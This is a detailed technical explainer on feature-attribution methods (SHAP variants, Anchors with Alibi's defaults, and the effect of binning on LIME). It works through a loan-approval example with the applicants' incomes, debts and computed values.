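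With many features, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the feature sets instead of all of them. In the version Aas and colleagues describe, the probability of drawing a set is proportional to its weight, and the regression then treats the drawn sets equally. Every drawn set helps estimate all the features' Shapley values at once. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) cites proofs that the estimates converge on the exact values as the sample grows.

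Explaining one prediction takes roughly as many model queries as the number of feature sets times the number of background cases, so 2,000 sets and 100 background cases require about 200,000 queries. Using fewer background cases saves time but adds noise. If the lender used 100 randomly chosen applicants as the background, the SHAP value for A's income would typically differ from 0.45 by about 0.04, even though no sampling of sets is needed with only two features.

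Better sampling can reduce the other source of noise. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) proposes Leverage SHAP, which first picks a set size, with every size from 1 to M − 1 equally likely, and then picks a random set of that size. In the paper's tests, it consistently beat the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) compares KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP theoretically. Its large-sample description of the error holds if the number of sampled sets is of the order of M(log M)⁴ for KernelSHAP and M(log M)² for Leverage SHAP. Both grow far more slowly than 2ᴹ, but a user cannot work out from these growth rates how many sets to draw.

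### TreeSHAP: using the structure of decision trees

TreeSHAP avoids sampling sets of features by using the trees' internal structure, so it works only for decision trees and models built from them, such as random forests and gradient boosting. A lender that can only query a supplier's model cannot use it.

The loan model can be written as a tree that splits on income at 60 and then, on the high-income side, on debt at 50. To calculate v(S), the original TreeSHAP algorithm sends the applicant down the tree. It follows the applicant's branch when the split is on a known feature; otherwise it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training cases. If only A's debt is known, 60% of the weight goes to the refusal on the low-income side. The other 40% reaches the debt split, where A's debt of 22 leads to approval, so v(debt) = 0.4.

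Repeating this walk for every set would still take exponential time. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm instead passes through each tree once, tracking what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. Because of linearity, the values for the whole model are the sums of those for its trees. The running time falls from the order of TL2ᴹ to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, M the number of features and D the maximum depth. In their test, explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. Interaction values take about M times as long.

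For a boosted classifier, the SHAP values usually add up to a difference in the raw score, which is measured in log-odds, so a SHAP value of 0.45 does not mean a change of 45 percentage points in the predicted probability.

### Marginal and conditional values

When features depend on each other, the two ways of filling in unknown values give different results. *Marginal* values come from the background data regardless of the known features, while *conditional* values come only from cases that match the applicant on those features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal draws because they are far easier to obtain.

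Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to show what is at stake. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. It returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data x₂ is always a copy of x₁. For a case in which both are 1:

| | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
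|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The marginal version gives x₁ all the credit because the model ignores x₂. The conditional version gives each feature half, because anyone who knows x₂ also knows x₁ and can predict the output. This is consistent with the dummy condition, which applies to the value function rather than the model, because knowing x₂ changes the expected output.

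Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is correct in principle as well as convenient. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what would happen if someone set one input to a given value. Entering a different x₂ would not change x₁, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. The argument requires no assumptions about causes in the real world, because it concerns only how the inputs affect the model's output. On this view, replacing the marginal approximation with a better estimate of the conditional expectation makes SHAP worse.

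Aas and colleagues made that replacement, following Lundberg and Lee's original definition, in which v(S) is the best prediction of the output given only the features in S. If those features carry information about the others, ignoring it gives a poor prediction. Marginal draws can also produce impossible cases that the model has never had to handle, and its outputs for them still enter the average.

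The x₁ example shows how these outputs can affect an explanation. A second model that returned x₂ instead of x₁ would give the same output as the first on every real case, since the two inputs are always equal, but marginal SHAP would give all the credit to x₁ for one model and to x₂ for the other. Those explanations correctly identify which input each program uses, but the difference between them has no meaning if the question is what the predictions show about real cases. Conditional SHAP gives both models the same explanation.

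Conditional values are harder to calculate because they require an estimate of how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones. Aas and colleagues tried assuming a Gaussian distribution, modelling the dependence separately from each feature's own distribution, and giving more weight to background cases that resemble the applicant. The similarity method worked well with up to about three known features, and the Gaussian-based methods did better with more. In a simulation with three Gaussian features and a linear model, all their methods beat ordinary KernelSHAP, which uses marginal draws, once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured error against the true conditional values, so this result doesn't count against marginal draws for someone who wants marginal values.

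Conditional values also depend on which columns are in the table. Suppose the lender adds a postcode score that is an exact copy of income, and the model ignores it. A's marginal values stay at 0.45 for income and 0.35 for debt, with 0 for the postcode score. The conditional values become 0.20 for income, 0.20 for the postcode score and 0.40 for debt, so debt now ranks above income although the model has not changed.

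### Two identical trees with different explanations

The original TreeSHAP is neither fully marginal nor fully conditional. Aas and colleagues say it accounts for some, but not all, of the dependence between features. They found that it could be highly inaccurate when features are dependent, again measured against conditional values. To see why, suppose that income and debt in the loan example are no longer independent, so that 80% of people with an income above 60 have debt below 50, but only 30% of the others do. Overall, 40% of people still have an income above 60 and 50% still have debt below 50, but the approval rate rises to 32%.

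The same loan rule can be written as a tree that splits on income first or on debt first. In the income-first tree, the debt split sits on the high-income branch, so its weights reflect only high-income applicants. The income split sits at the top, so its weights reflect everyone, whatever A's debt. In the debt-first tree, the roles are reversed. The explanations of A's approval are:

| Method | Income | Debt |
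|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Conditional | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Original TreeSHAP, income split first | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Original TreeSHAP, debt split first | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Each of the four rows adds up to 0.68, the difference between A's output and the new average, so you can't tell from the sum which version a program used. The last two rows are harder to defend than the others, because two models with the same output for every possible applicant get opposite rankings.

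According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the software offers both this original, "path-dependent" version and a marginal one, which recent releases use by default. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common packages also take the marginal approach. Analysts may need to recalculate older TreeSHAP results before comparing them with new ones.

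### Choosing between the two

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a particular model works should use marginal values, while someone using the model to learn about the world may prefer conditional ones.

Their example of the first purpose is a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults on Lending Club data. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them with the average, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The test favours marginal values almost by construction, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is exactly the change produced by such a replacement.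 But it also shows that applicants who act on conditional values may change a feature that the model doesn't use.

For the other purpose, the researchers took real gene-expression data on 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by the average size of their conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by their marginal values. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features, improved the marginal ranking by a similar amount. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing to compute the conditional values took six hours.

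A third example shows a possible use for crediting features outside the model. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model but still received conditional credit, because it correlates with the features that were. Similarly, a lender could use conditional values to detect that its model tracks a protected characteristic it deliberately excluded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could detect this too.

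Marginal values are the better choice for A and B, who want to know how the lender's model treated their applications, because these values cannot credit a feature that the model ignores. Their main weakness is that they rely on unrealistic cases, so a lender whose model uses strongly dependent features should check how many of the generated applicants could exist.

Conditional values have become easier to compute since these papers appeared. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) estimate v(S) with a regression that predicts the model's output from the features in S. With eight features, this means 254 separate regressions. They used TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions for a new table without retraining. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests. In the others, it was only slightly less accurate than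 the best method and took a fraction of the time. Those others included tests on models whose output jumps abruptly, as the loan model's does, where tree-based estimates did slightly better. Computing time is now a weaker reason to avoid conditional values, though speed alone doesn't settle which kind of value to use.

### Other replacements and a more basic objection

Some programs replace each absent feature with a single reference value, such as the feature's average. This needs only one prediction per set, but a small change in a reference value can greatly change the result. The average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 50. With that applicant as the reference, A gets 0.5 for each feature. If the average debt in the lender's sample were 49.9, the reference applicant would meet the debt condition, and A would get 1 for income and 0 for debt. B would get 0 for both features in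 either case, because the model refuses the reference applicant too.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such choices matter to the people who read the explanations. It compared eight versions of SHAP, including fixed references, marginal draws and conditional draws. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with the same display but different SHAP values, or with no explanation. Across 3,735 reviews, no version made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. Participants also found some versions clearer than others. These results count against choosing a version because analysts like it, though they do not show which version describes a model correctly.

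Other critics argue that explanations should not be based on the expected output at all. *The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that an average is not well defined when the outputs are categories. If a lender can refuse, refer or approve an application, for example, coding the decisions as 0, 1 and 2 would give different SHAP values from coding them as 0, 1 and 10. Explaining the probability of one decision at a time avoids that problem.

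Even when a model's output is numerical, exact SHAP values can mislead about which features matter. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents examples, which more accurate computation would not fix. B's refusal shows how people can disagree about whether a feature matters. An income of 55 guarantees refusal at every level of debt, so someone looking for the features that determined the outcome would give debt no role. SHAP gives it 0.10 because low debt improves the expected output when B's income is unknown. Marginal and conditional draws give the same result here because income and debt are independent in the loan model.

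## Finding a sufficient rule with Anchors

B's income alone guarantees the refusal, and Anchors searches for sufficient conditions of this kind. For B, it can return the rule "income at most 60", with estimates of how often the model refuses applicants who satisfy the rule and what share of all applicants satisfy it.

### What counts as an anchor

A rule R consists of conditions joined by "and". If x is the explained case and z is a perturbed sample, R is an anchor for x when x satisfies R and

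prec(R) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies R) ≥ τ

The user chooses the threshold τ, and 0.95 is the usual value. Calculating the precision exactly would take a query for every possible sample, so the method has to estimate it. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ask only for a probable guarantee:

P(prec(R) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the risk the user accepts that a rule is less precise than it should be.

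Many rules can pass this test. A rule that repeats all of A's exact values has a precision of 1, but it applies to nobody else. The method therefore searches for the passing rule with the largest coverage, cov(R) = P(z satisfies R). *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, searched for the shortest rule instead. Short rules often have high coverage, but not always. In the loan example, "income above 90" covers 10% of applicants, while "income above 10 and debt at most 90" covers 81%.

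A rule's maximum coverage depends on how common its prediction is. The loan model approves 20% of applicants, so a rule that predicts approval with a precision of at least 0.95 can cover at most 0.2/0.95 ≈ 21% of them. For a rule that predicts refusal, the maximum is 84%. A coverage of 20% is therefore almost the best possible for A but would be poor for B.

Like fidelity, precision measures agreement with the model, not whether the model is right. *Anchor explanations for income prediction*, a worked example from Seldon, the company behind the explanation library Alibi, uses a model that predicts 86% of test cases correctly. An anchor for one of the model's wrong predictions could still have a precision of 1.

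### Conditions at bin edges

A condition on a categorical feature can only require the case's own value, such as "never married". Numeric features need bins. According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, Alibi creates one condition for each bin edge, which is "above the edge" if the case's value is above it and "at most the edge" otherwise.

Decile bins have nine edges, so A's income of 62 gives nine conditions: above 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60, and at most 70, 80 or 90. A's debt of 22 gives another nine. If the search picks two conditions on the same feature, the code prints them as one interval, such as 60 < income ≤ 70.

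Seldon's documentation for Alibi describes the method differently, with each numeric feature in a rule staying in the same bin as the case. If each condition had to be a single decile bin, A's best rule would be "income between 60 and 70 and debt between 20 and 30", which covers 1% of applicants instead of 20%. The rules that Ribeiro and colleagues print, such as 28 < age ≤ 37, fit either design.

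### Samples that satisfy a rule

Estimating a rule's precision requires perturbed samples that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues produce them from a validation dataset by holding the rule's conditions fixed and drawing the rest of the row as a whole.

Alibi's code does this by combining real rows. To test "income above 60", it picks a random past applicant and replaces their income with that of another past applicant who earns more than 60. If the rule has conditions on several features, the code takes all their values from the same second applicant, as long as enough rows satisfy the whole rule. By default the code draws 100 samples at a time. A rule that covers 1% of a 5,000-row dataset has only 50 matching rows, so the code builds the other 50 samples by combining rows that each satisfy only part of the rule.

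Alibi's samples are more realistic than LIME's because LIME draws every feature separately. Alibi's samples keep the correlations among the features in the rule and among the features outside it, but lose any correlation between the two groups.

This affects the precision that Alibi reports. In one version of the loan example, 80% of people with an income above 60 have debt below 50, compared with 50% of all applicants. The model approves 80% of real applicants with an income above 60. But Alibi samples debts from all applicants, so it gives "income above 60" a precision of only 50%. Marginal SHAP values are also calculated as if the unknown features were independent of the known ones.

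Coverage doesn't have this problem, because the code estimates it from unaltered training rows (10,000 by default). The precision and coverage printed under a rule therefore describe different populations. A precision of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of the real cases under the rule get the same prediction, which is one reason to check the rule on data that the search did not use.

### The search, step by step

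Even two features allow many rules. A rule can set any of six lower limits on A's income or none, and any of three upper limits or none, which makes 28 combinations. Debt has 24, so there are 28 × 24 = 672 possible rules. With 20 such features, there would be more than 10²⁷. Anchors cannot test them all, so it starts from short rules and adds one condition at a time.

Alibi first tests the empty rule, which has no conditions and applies to everyone. For A, only about 20% of random samples get the same prediction, so the empty rule fails. In the first round, each of the 18 conditions is a candidate on its own. Some of their true precisions, which the search doesn't know, are:

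| Candidate rule for A | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| income above 60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| income above 50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| debt at most 50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| debt at most 30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| debt at most 60 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| income at most 70 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

Sampling all 18 equally would waste queries on candidates like the last one. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler looking for the best of several slot machines. Each candidate is a machine, and each query is a play that pays out if the sample gets A's prediction. The search uses KL-LUCB, a procedure that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013:

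1. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision from the samples drawn so far.
2. Find the candidate with the highest observed precision (the leader) and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound (the rival).
3. Draw more samples for these two only, and update the bounds.
4. Stop when the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower bound.

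With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the leader's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. If a candidate has an observed precision of p after n samples, its bounds are the smallest and largest values of q for which

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ β

The term in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the procedure's name. It measures how implausible a true precision of q would be after observing p. The limit β is larger when δ is smaller or when there are more candidates.

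These bounds are tight when the precision is close to 1, as it is for anchors. If every sample has agreed with the prediction, the lower bound passes 0.95 after 45 samples with β = 2.3, the value Alibi uses by default to decide whether to accept a rule. The Hoeffding bounds used in *Nothing Else Matters* are simpler, but at the same β they would need 461 samples to pass 0.95.

At Alibi's defaults, the first round for A takes a few thousand queries, most of them on "income above 60" and the four candidates with a precision of 0.40. "Income above 60" nearly always wins. In the second round, the search adds each of the other conditions to it:

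| Second-round rule for A | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| income above 60 and debt at most 60 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| income above 60 and debt at most 50 | 1 | 0.20 |
| income above 60 and debt at most 40 | 1 | 0.16 |
| income above 60 and debt at most 30 | 1 | 0.12 |
| income above 60 and at most 70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Three rules have a precision of 1, and the *beam width* determines which of them the user sees. Beam search keeps the most precise candidates from each round, up to the beam width, and extends all of them in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues use a beam width of ten, which keeps all three rules, and the search returns the one with the largest coverage, "income above 60 and debt at most 50".

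Seldon's Alibi library keeps only one candidate by default. It ranks candidates by observed precision, without using coverage to break ties, so it may return a rule with a debt limit of 50, 40 or 30. All three rules are true, but a reader who took 30 for the lender's limit would be off by 20 points. Raising the beam width to ten avoids this error here but requires more queries.

The paper's search accepts a rule when the lower bound on its precision exceeds τ. It then continues with longer rules, but only those that cover more than the best accepted rule so far. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so the candidates eventually run out. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), an analysis of Anchors for text, points out that the search uses the high-precision rules selected by KL-LUCB in place of all possible rules. The result is therefore approximate and may not have the largest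 possible coverage.

Alibi's acceptance test is looser than the paper's, and several other defaults differ:

| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues | Alibi default |
|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold | τ = 0.95 | `threshold` = 0.95 |
| Accepted risk | δ = 0.05 | `delta` = 0.1 |
| Tolerance between candidates | ε = 0.1 | `tau` = 0.15 |
| Beam width | 10 | `beam_size` = 1 |
| Rule accepted if | lower bound above 0.95 | observed precision at least 0.95 and lower bound above 0.90 |

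The names are a trap for anyone moving between the two, because `tau` in Alibi is the paper's ε, not its τ.

The looser test saves many queries. With Alibi's δ, a rule with an observed precision of 0.97 passes after 63 samples, while raising the lower bound above 0.95 would take 471. But the test can accept a rule whose true precision is 0.92 or 0.93. At the default threshold, the code rejects a rule as soon as its observed precision is below 0.95, without drawing more samples. A rule with a true precision close to 0.95 can therefore pass in one run and fail in the next.

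### The rules for A and B

With decile edges and a beam width of ten, the results are:

| Applicant | Rule | Prediction | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | income above 60 and debt at most 50 | approve | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | income at most 60 | refuse | 1 | 0.6 |

The model requires debt below 50, so a debt of exactly 50 breaks A's rule, but that single value has a probability of zero.

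Unlike the LIME coefficients and the SHAP values, these rules give the thresholds, so A can see how small the income margin is. The rules are this good because decile edges happen to fall at 60 and 50. With quartile edges, no rule for A would reach a precision of 0.95.

B's rule is a correct reason for the refusal, but it doesn't show B how to get approved. If B's income rose to 65, the rule would no longer apply, because an anchor covers only the cases that meet its conditions. B could learn about the debt limit only from A's rule.

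The choice of τ also affects what B learns. The rule "income at most 70" has a precision of 0.93, so it fails at τ = 0.95 but passes at τ = 0.9. With τ = 0.9, the paper's search would choose it over "income at most 60" because its coverage, 0.7, is higher. B would then see a limit 10 thousand above the real one.

Any precision below 1 allows exceptions, and these can lie right next to the explained case. Suppose the lender's real income limit were 61. The rule "Income above 60 and debt at most 50" would still have a precision of 0.975, because it would be wrong only for incomes between 60 and 61. A's income would seem to be 2 thousand above the limit but would be only 1 thousand above it. Alibi stores up to ten samples that satisfied the rule but got a different prediction, and it is worth checking whether they cluster near one of the rule's limits.

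### The 2018 comparison with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on three tabular datasets. The adult dataset records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the recidivism dataset records whether someone released from prison was arrested again, and the lending dataset records whether a Lending Club loan turned out badly. They trained a logistic regression, a model of 400 boosted trees and a neural network with two layers of 50 units on each dataset.

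Some of the rules exposed serious faults. For one person in the recidivism data, the boosted trees predicted a new arrest under the rule "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". The researchers concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair, because race and gender featured prominently in its anchors.

For the numerical comparison, they explained every case in a validation set and simulated a user who applied each explanation to the cases in a separate test set. Precision here is the share of the user's predictions that matched the model's, and coverage is the share of test cases for which the user made a prediction. An anchor applies only where its conditions hold. LIME has no such limit, so they simulated one user who applied LIME's weights to every case, and another who made a prediction only if the weights gave a sufficiently high probability.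 They set that cut-off so that the second user's precision matched that of Anchors. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset and model | Precision: Anchors | Precision: LIME, every case | Coverage: Anchors | Coverage: LIME, with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Adult, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
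| Recidivism, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Recidivism, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Lending, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Lending, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchors had much higher precision throughout, but the test favoured it. Its search accepts only rules with an estimated precision of at least 95%, whereas LIME does not guarantee that its weights apply to other cases, and applying them everywhere is a misuse. Still, the first comparison shows that in the recidivism data, a user who treated LIME's weights for one person as a general formula would have been wrong about the neural network's predictions a third of the time.

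The coverage results are closer. At equal precision, LIME covered more cases in five of the nine comparisons and Anchors in four. The researchers chose LIME's cut-offs, which ranged from 67% to 91%, by looking at the test set. A real user couldn't do that, so the figures show LIME at its best. The same paper's study with human participants removes the need to guess how people would use an explanation.

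Absolute coverage matters as much as the comparison, and it can be low. For the recidivism neural network, the average anchor applied to about one test case in 90. Average precision on the test set was also slightly below 95% for two of the three recidivism models. The precision guarantee applies to perturbed samples, so it doesn't strictly extend to new cases.

### How the method fails in practice

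When a prediction depends on many small contributions, no short rule can guarantee it. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from the adult data, a man whose predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 was 0.57, just over the decision boundary. His anchor had nine conditions, including his country, race, age group, education and occupation, and left only three of his twelve features free to vary. A reader learns little from it except that the prediction was fragile. They suggest that LIME may give more insight in such cases, although readers may still apply its weights where they don't hold.

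A long rule with tiny coverage is therefore a sign that the case may be close to the boundary. A case with a short rule and large coverage can also be close to it. For example, A's income is only 2 thousand above the limit, yet A's rule has two conditions and almost the largest coverage possible.

The opposite failure is an empty rule, which Seldon's documentation describes as typical of very imbalanced datasets. If a model refuses 99% of applicants, a rule with no conditions already predicts "refuse" correctly for 99% of them, so the search can stop there. At its default settings, Alibi returns the empty rule if at least 99 of the first 100 random samples get the same prediction as the case. For a refused applicant, that would happen in about 74% of runs if the model refused 99% of people, and in 40% of runs if it refused 98%. At 98%, the same applicant could get an empty rule from one random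 seed and a rule about income from another. The few approved applicants would get very narrow rules instead, since no anchor for them could cover more than about 2% of people.

An applicant can also have several valid anchors. Applicant C, with an income of 15 and a debt of 85, fails both of the lender's conditions, so "income at most 60" and "debt above 50" each guarantee a refusal. With decile edges, nine single conditions have a precision of 1, and their coverage ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. The search returns "income at most 60" with a beam width of ten, but could return any of the nine with Alibi's default. In either case, C learns about only one of the two failed conditions. Günther and colleagues note that anchors may not be unique, whereas SHAP values are once the value function is fixed. A rule may also contain an unnecessary condition, because the search adds conditions but never removes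 them.

When numeric features are binned, the search can fail to find a valid rule, because two people in the same bins can get different predictions. According to the Anchors paper, this cannot happen because a rule that matches the case exactly is always an anchor, but that holds only for exact values. When the search fails, Alibi logs a warning and returns a rule that missed the precision threshold. Its documentation describes this as the failed rule with the highest coverage, but the code picks the one with the highest estimated precision. The output still looks like an anchor, so a user who doesn't see the warning has to compare the printed precision with the threshold to notice the failure.

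Even a successful search can be slow. Validating rules takes heavy sampling, especially with many features, which the Alan Turing Institute lists as a limitation. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes. With 20 numeric features, quartile bins give 60 candidates in the first round and decile bins give 180. A wider beam multiplies the candidates in later rounds. A larger ε or δ reduces the number of samples but makes the choice between candidates less reliable. *MAnchors* (2025) is designed to save time by storing rules from earlier explanations and adapting them to new cases.

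The result that Günther and colleagues proved for SHAP also holds for anchors. They are informative about a decision tree only if the reader knows that the tree is shallow, and more computing power would not remove this limit. A deep enough tree can make exceptions so small that they barely affect a rule's precision, so the reader cannot be sure of the output for any other applicant, even one who satisfies the rule. But if A knew that the lender's tree had only two splits, the rule "income above 60 and debt at most 50" would almost determine how the tree treats everyone else, because if it approved any other group, a broader rule would have been possible.

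## What binning removes from an explanation

The anchors for A and B gave the lender's exact limits only because decile edges happened to fall at 60 and 50. LIME's default quartile edges fall at 25, 50 and 75, so A's income of 62 and B's income of 55 land in the same bin. When LIME or Anchors bins a feature, its explanation can show the model's exact limit only if a bin edge falls there. SHAP avoids this problem when it works on exact values.

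### From a value to an indicator

People use bins because they often think in ranges. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, contrast "high sugar content" with 70 g of sugar per 100 g of a product. An indicator for the exact amount would be 1 only at 70 g, so it would not distinguish 0 g from 100 g. A bin for high sugar content is closer to what a shopper wants to know.

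The price is a loss of information. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, identify two many-to-one steps between a numeric value and a same-bin indicator:

1. *Binning* makes all values in a bin indistinguishable. Incomes of 51, 62 and 74 all become "between 50 and 75".
2. *Merging* combines all the bins other than the case's own. In an explanation of A, incomes of 12, 40 and 90 all become "different".

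Merging loses nothing if a feature has only two bins, because "different" can then mean only the other bin. It loses a lot with quartile bins, where "different" can mean any of three. Income and debt together have 16 combinations of quartile bins, which the indicators reduce to four groups: both bins match A's (one combination), only income matches (three), only debt matches (three), and neither matches (nine). With ten features, about a million combinations become 1,024 groups.

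To judge a grouping, Sokol and Flach calculate the average squared difference between each output and the mean output of its group. Applied to the loan model, with every sample weighted equally, their measure shows how much each step costs:

| What is known about an applicant | Average squared error | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| exact income and debt | 0 | 100% |
| quartile bins of income and debt | 0.030 | 81% |
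| same-bin indicators for A | 0.142 | 11% |
| weighted sum of the indicators | 0.143 | 10% |
| nothing | 0.160 | 0% |

Most of the loss comes from merging. Someone who knew an applicant's two quartile bins could predict the decision well, because the lender treats everyone alike in 14 of the 16 combinations. The indicators put incomes below 50, which always lead to refusal, together with incomes above 75, which lead to approval whenever debt is below 50. After that, adding the two effects together costs hardly anything more. (LIME's R² for A is slightly higher, at about 0.13, because of its default weights and sampling.)

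Better bin edges would not necessarily prevent this loss. In an example from Sokol and Flach, the bins closely follow the model's decision boundary. The model predicts red in one bin neighbouring the explained case and green in two further bins. Merging combines all three, so the surrogate cannot represent the boundary that the bins had captured.

### From an indicator back to a value

A model needs actual numbers as input, and an indicator does not determine them. Sokol and Flach describe generating them with up to two random draws. If the indicator is 0, the program first picks one of the merged bins at random. Then, whether the indicator is 0 or 1, it draws a random value from inside the bin.

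Text doesn't have this problem, because the original sentence and the list of words that an explanation method removes determine exactly what the model receives. The same is true of an image once the user has chosen its segments and the colour that covers the removed ones.

Tabular LIME needs only part of this procedure. The algorithm that Garreau and von Luxburg analyse picks a bin first and derives the indicator from it, so it doesn't have to undo the merging, but it still has to draw a value inside the bin.

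Samples with identical indicators can therefore have different outputs, and the mean output of each group changes slightly from run to run. This accounts for nearly all of the run-to-run variation of roughly 0.015 in A's coefficients. Drawing more samples would reduce the variation but not recover the lost information, so A and B would get the same explanation even with unlimited samples.

### What determines the coefficients

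Sokol and Flach solved the surrogate's regression exactly for two features, using ordinary least squares without a penalty. For A, with every sample weighted equally, the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁ (income) and β₂ (debt) satisfy three equations:

β₀ + aβ₁ + bβ₂ = mean output of all samples

β₀ + β₁ + rβ₂ = mean output of samples in A's income bin

β₀ + sβ₁ + β₂ = mean output of samples in A's debt bin

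Here a is the share of all samples that fall in A's income bin, and b is the share that fall in A's debt bin. Of the samples in the income bin, r is the share that are also in the debt bin. Of all the samples in the debt bin, s is the share that are also in the income bin.

LIME picks each quartile bin with equal probability, so all four shares are 1/4. The three means are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Solving the equations gives β₀ = 0.1, β₁ = 0.133 and β₂ = 0.267, the same values that Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives.

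Nothing else about the model enters the equations, so very different models can have the same explanation. Suppose a lender required debt below 50 and an income either between 50 and 65 or above 75. The model would still approve 60% of incomes in A's bin when debt is low enough, and all three means would stay the same, so LIME's explanation of A would not change. But this lender would approve B, and would refuse A if A's income rose to 70.

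The equations also show that the explanation depends on the number of samples in each region. Sokol and Flach illustrate this with 24 data points and two sets of bins, one based on quantiles and the other on the model's decision boundary. They add six points to the second set, which makes r 1/2 and s 1/3 in both. If the mean outputs in the case's bins also match, a surrogate without an intercept gives the same explanation for both sets, even though only one follows the boundary. They warn that someone could manipulate an explanation in this way without changing the model.

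LIME always picks the bins with equal probability, so a user cannot change the shares directly. The dataset still determines where the edges fall. Suppose the lender gives LIME a dataset in which incomes are spread evenly between 40 and 100. The quartile edges are now 55, 70 and 85, and A falls in the 55–70 bin:

| Income bin | Share above 60 | Mean output |
|---|---|---|
| 40–55 | 0 | 0 |
| 55–70 (A's bin) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
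| 70–85 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 85–100 | 1 | 1/2 |

The mean output is 1/3 both in A's bin and across the other three bins, so LIME gives A's income a coefficient of zero. But the model approves A only because A's income is above 60. An auditor who receives a LIME explanation from a lender therefore needs to know which dataset produced the bins.

Samples outside both of the case's bins can change LIME's coefficients, because LIME fits an intercept and those samples are part of the overall mean in the first equation. Sokol and Flach also conclude that such samples can affect only the intercept, which is not correct for LIME. Suppose the lender starts a hardship scheme that approves everyone with an income below 25 and debt above 50, none of whom share a bin with A. The overall mean rises from 0.2 to 0.325, A's debt coefficient falls from 0.267 to 0.1, and A's income coefficient falls from 0.133 to −0.033.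 In a surrogate without an intercept, A's coefficients would be 0.213 for income and 0.347 for debt, and the scheme would not affect them.

However, Sokol and Flach correctly conclude in the same paper that, for a fixed set of samples, only the edges of the case's own bin affect the indicators, so moving the edge at 25 would not change the explanation of A. They therefore find little benefit in using more than three bins per feature with these indicators: one for the case, one below it and one above it.

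### The same explanation for everyone in a bin

The surrogate predicts 0.5 for both A and B, although the model outputs 1 for A and 0 for B. A and B differ only in income, and the indicators remove that difference.

The table compares A and B with two other applicants who also have a debt of 22:

| Income | Model output | LIME coefficient for income | Surrogate's prediction | SHAP value of income |
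|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | −0.267 | 0.2 | −0.30 |
| 55 (B) | 0 | 0.133 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| 62 (A) | 1 | 0.133 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
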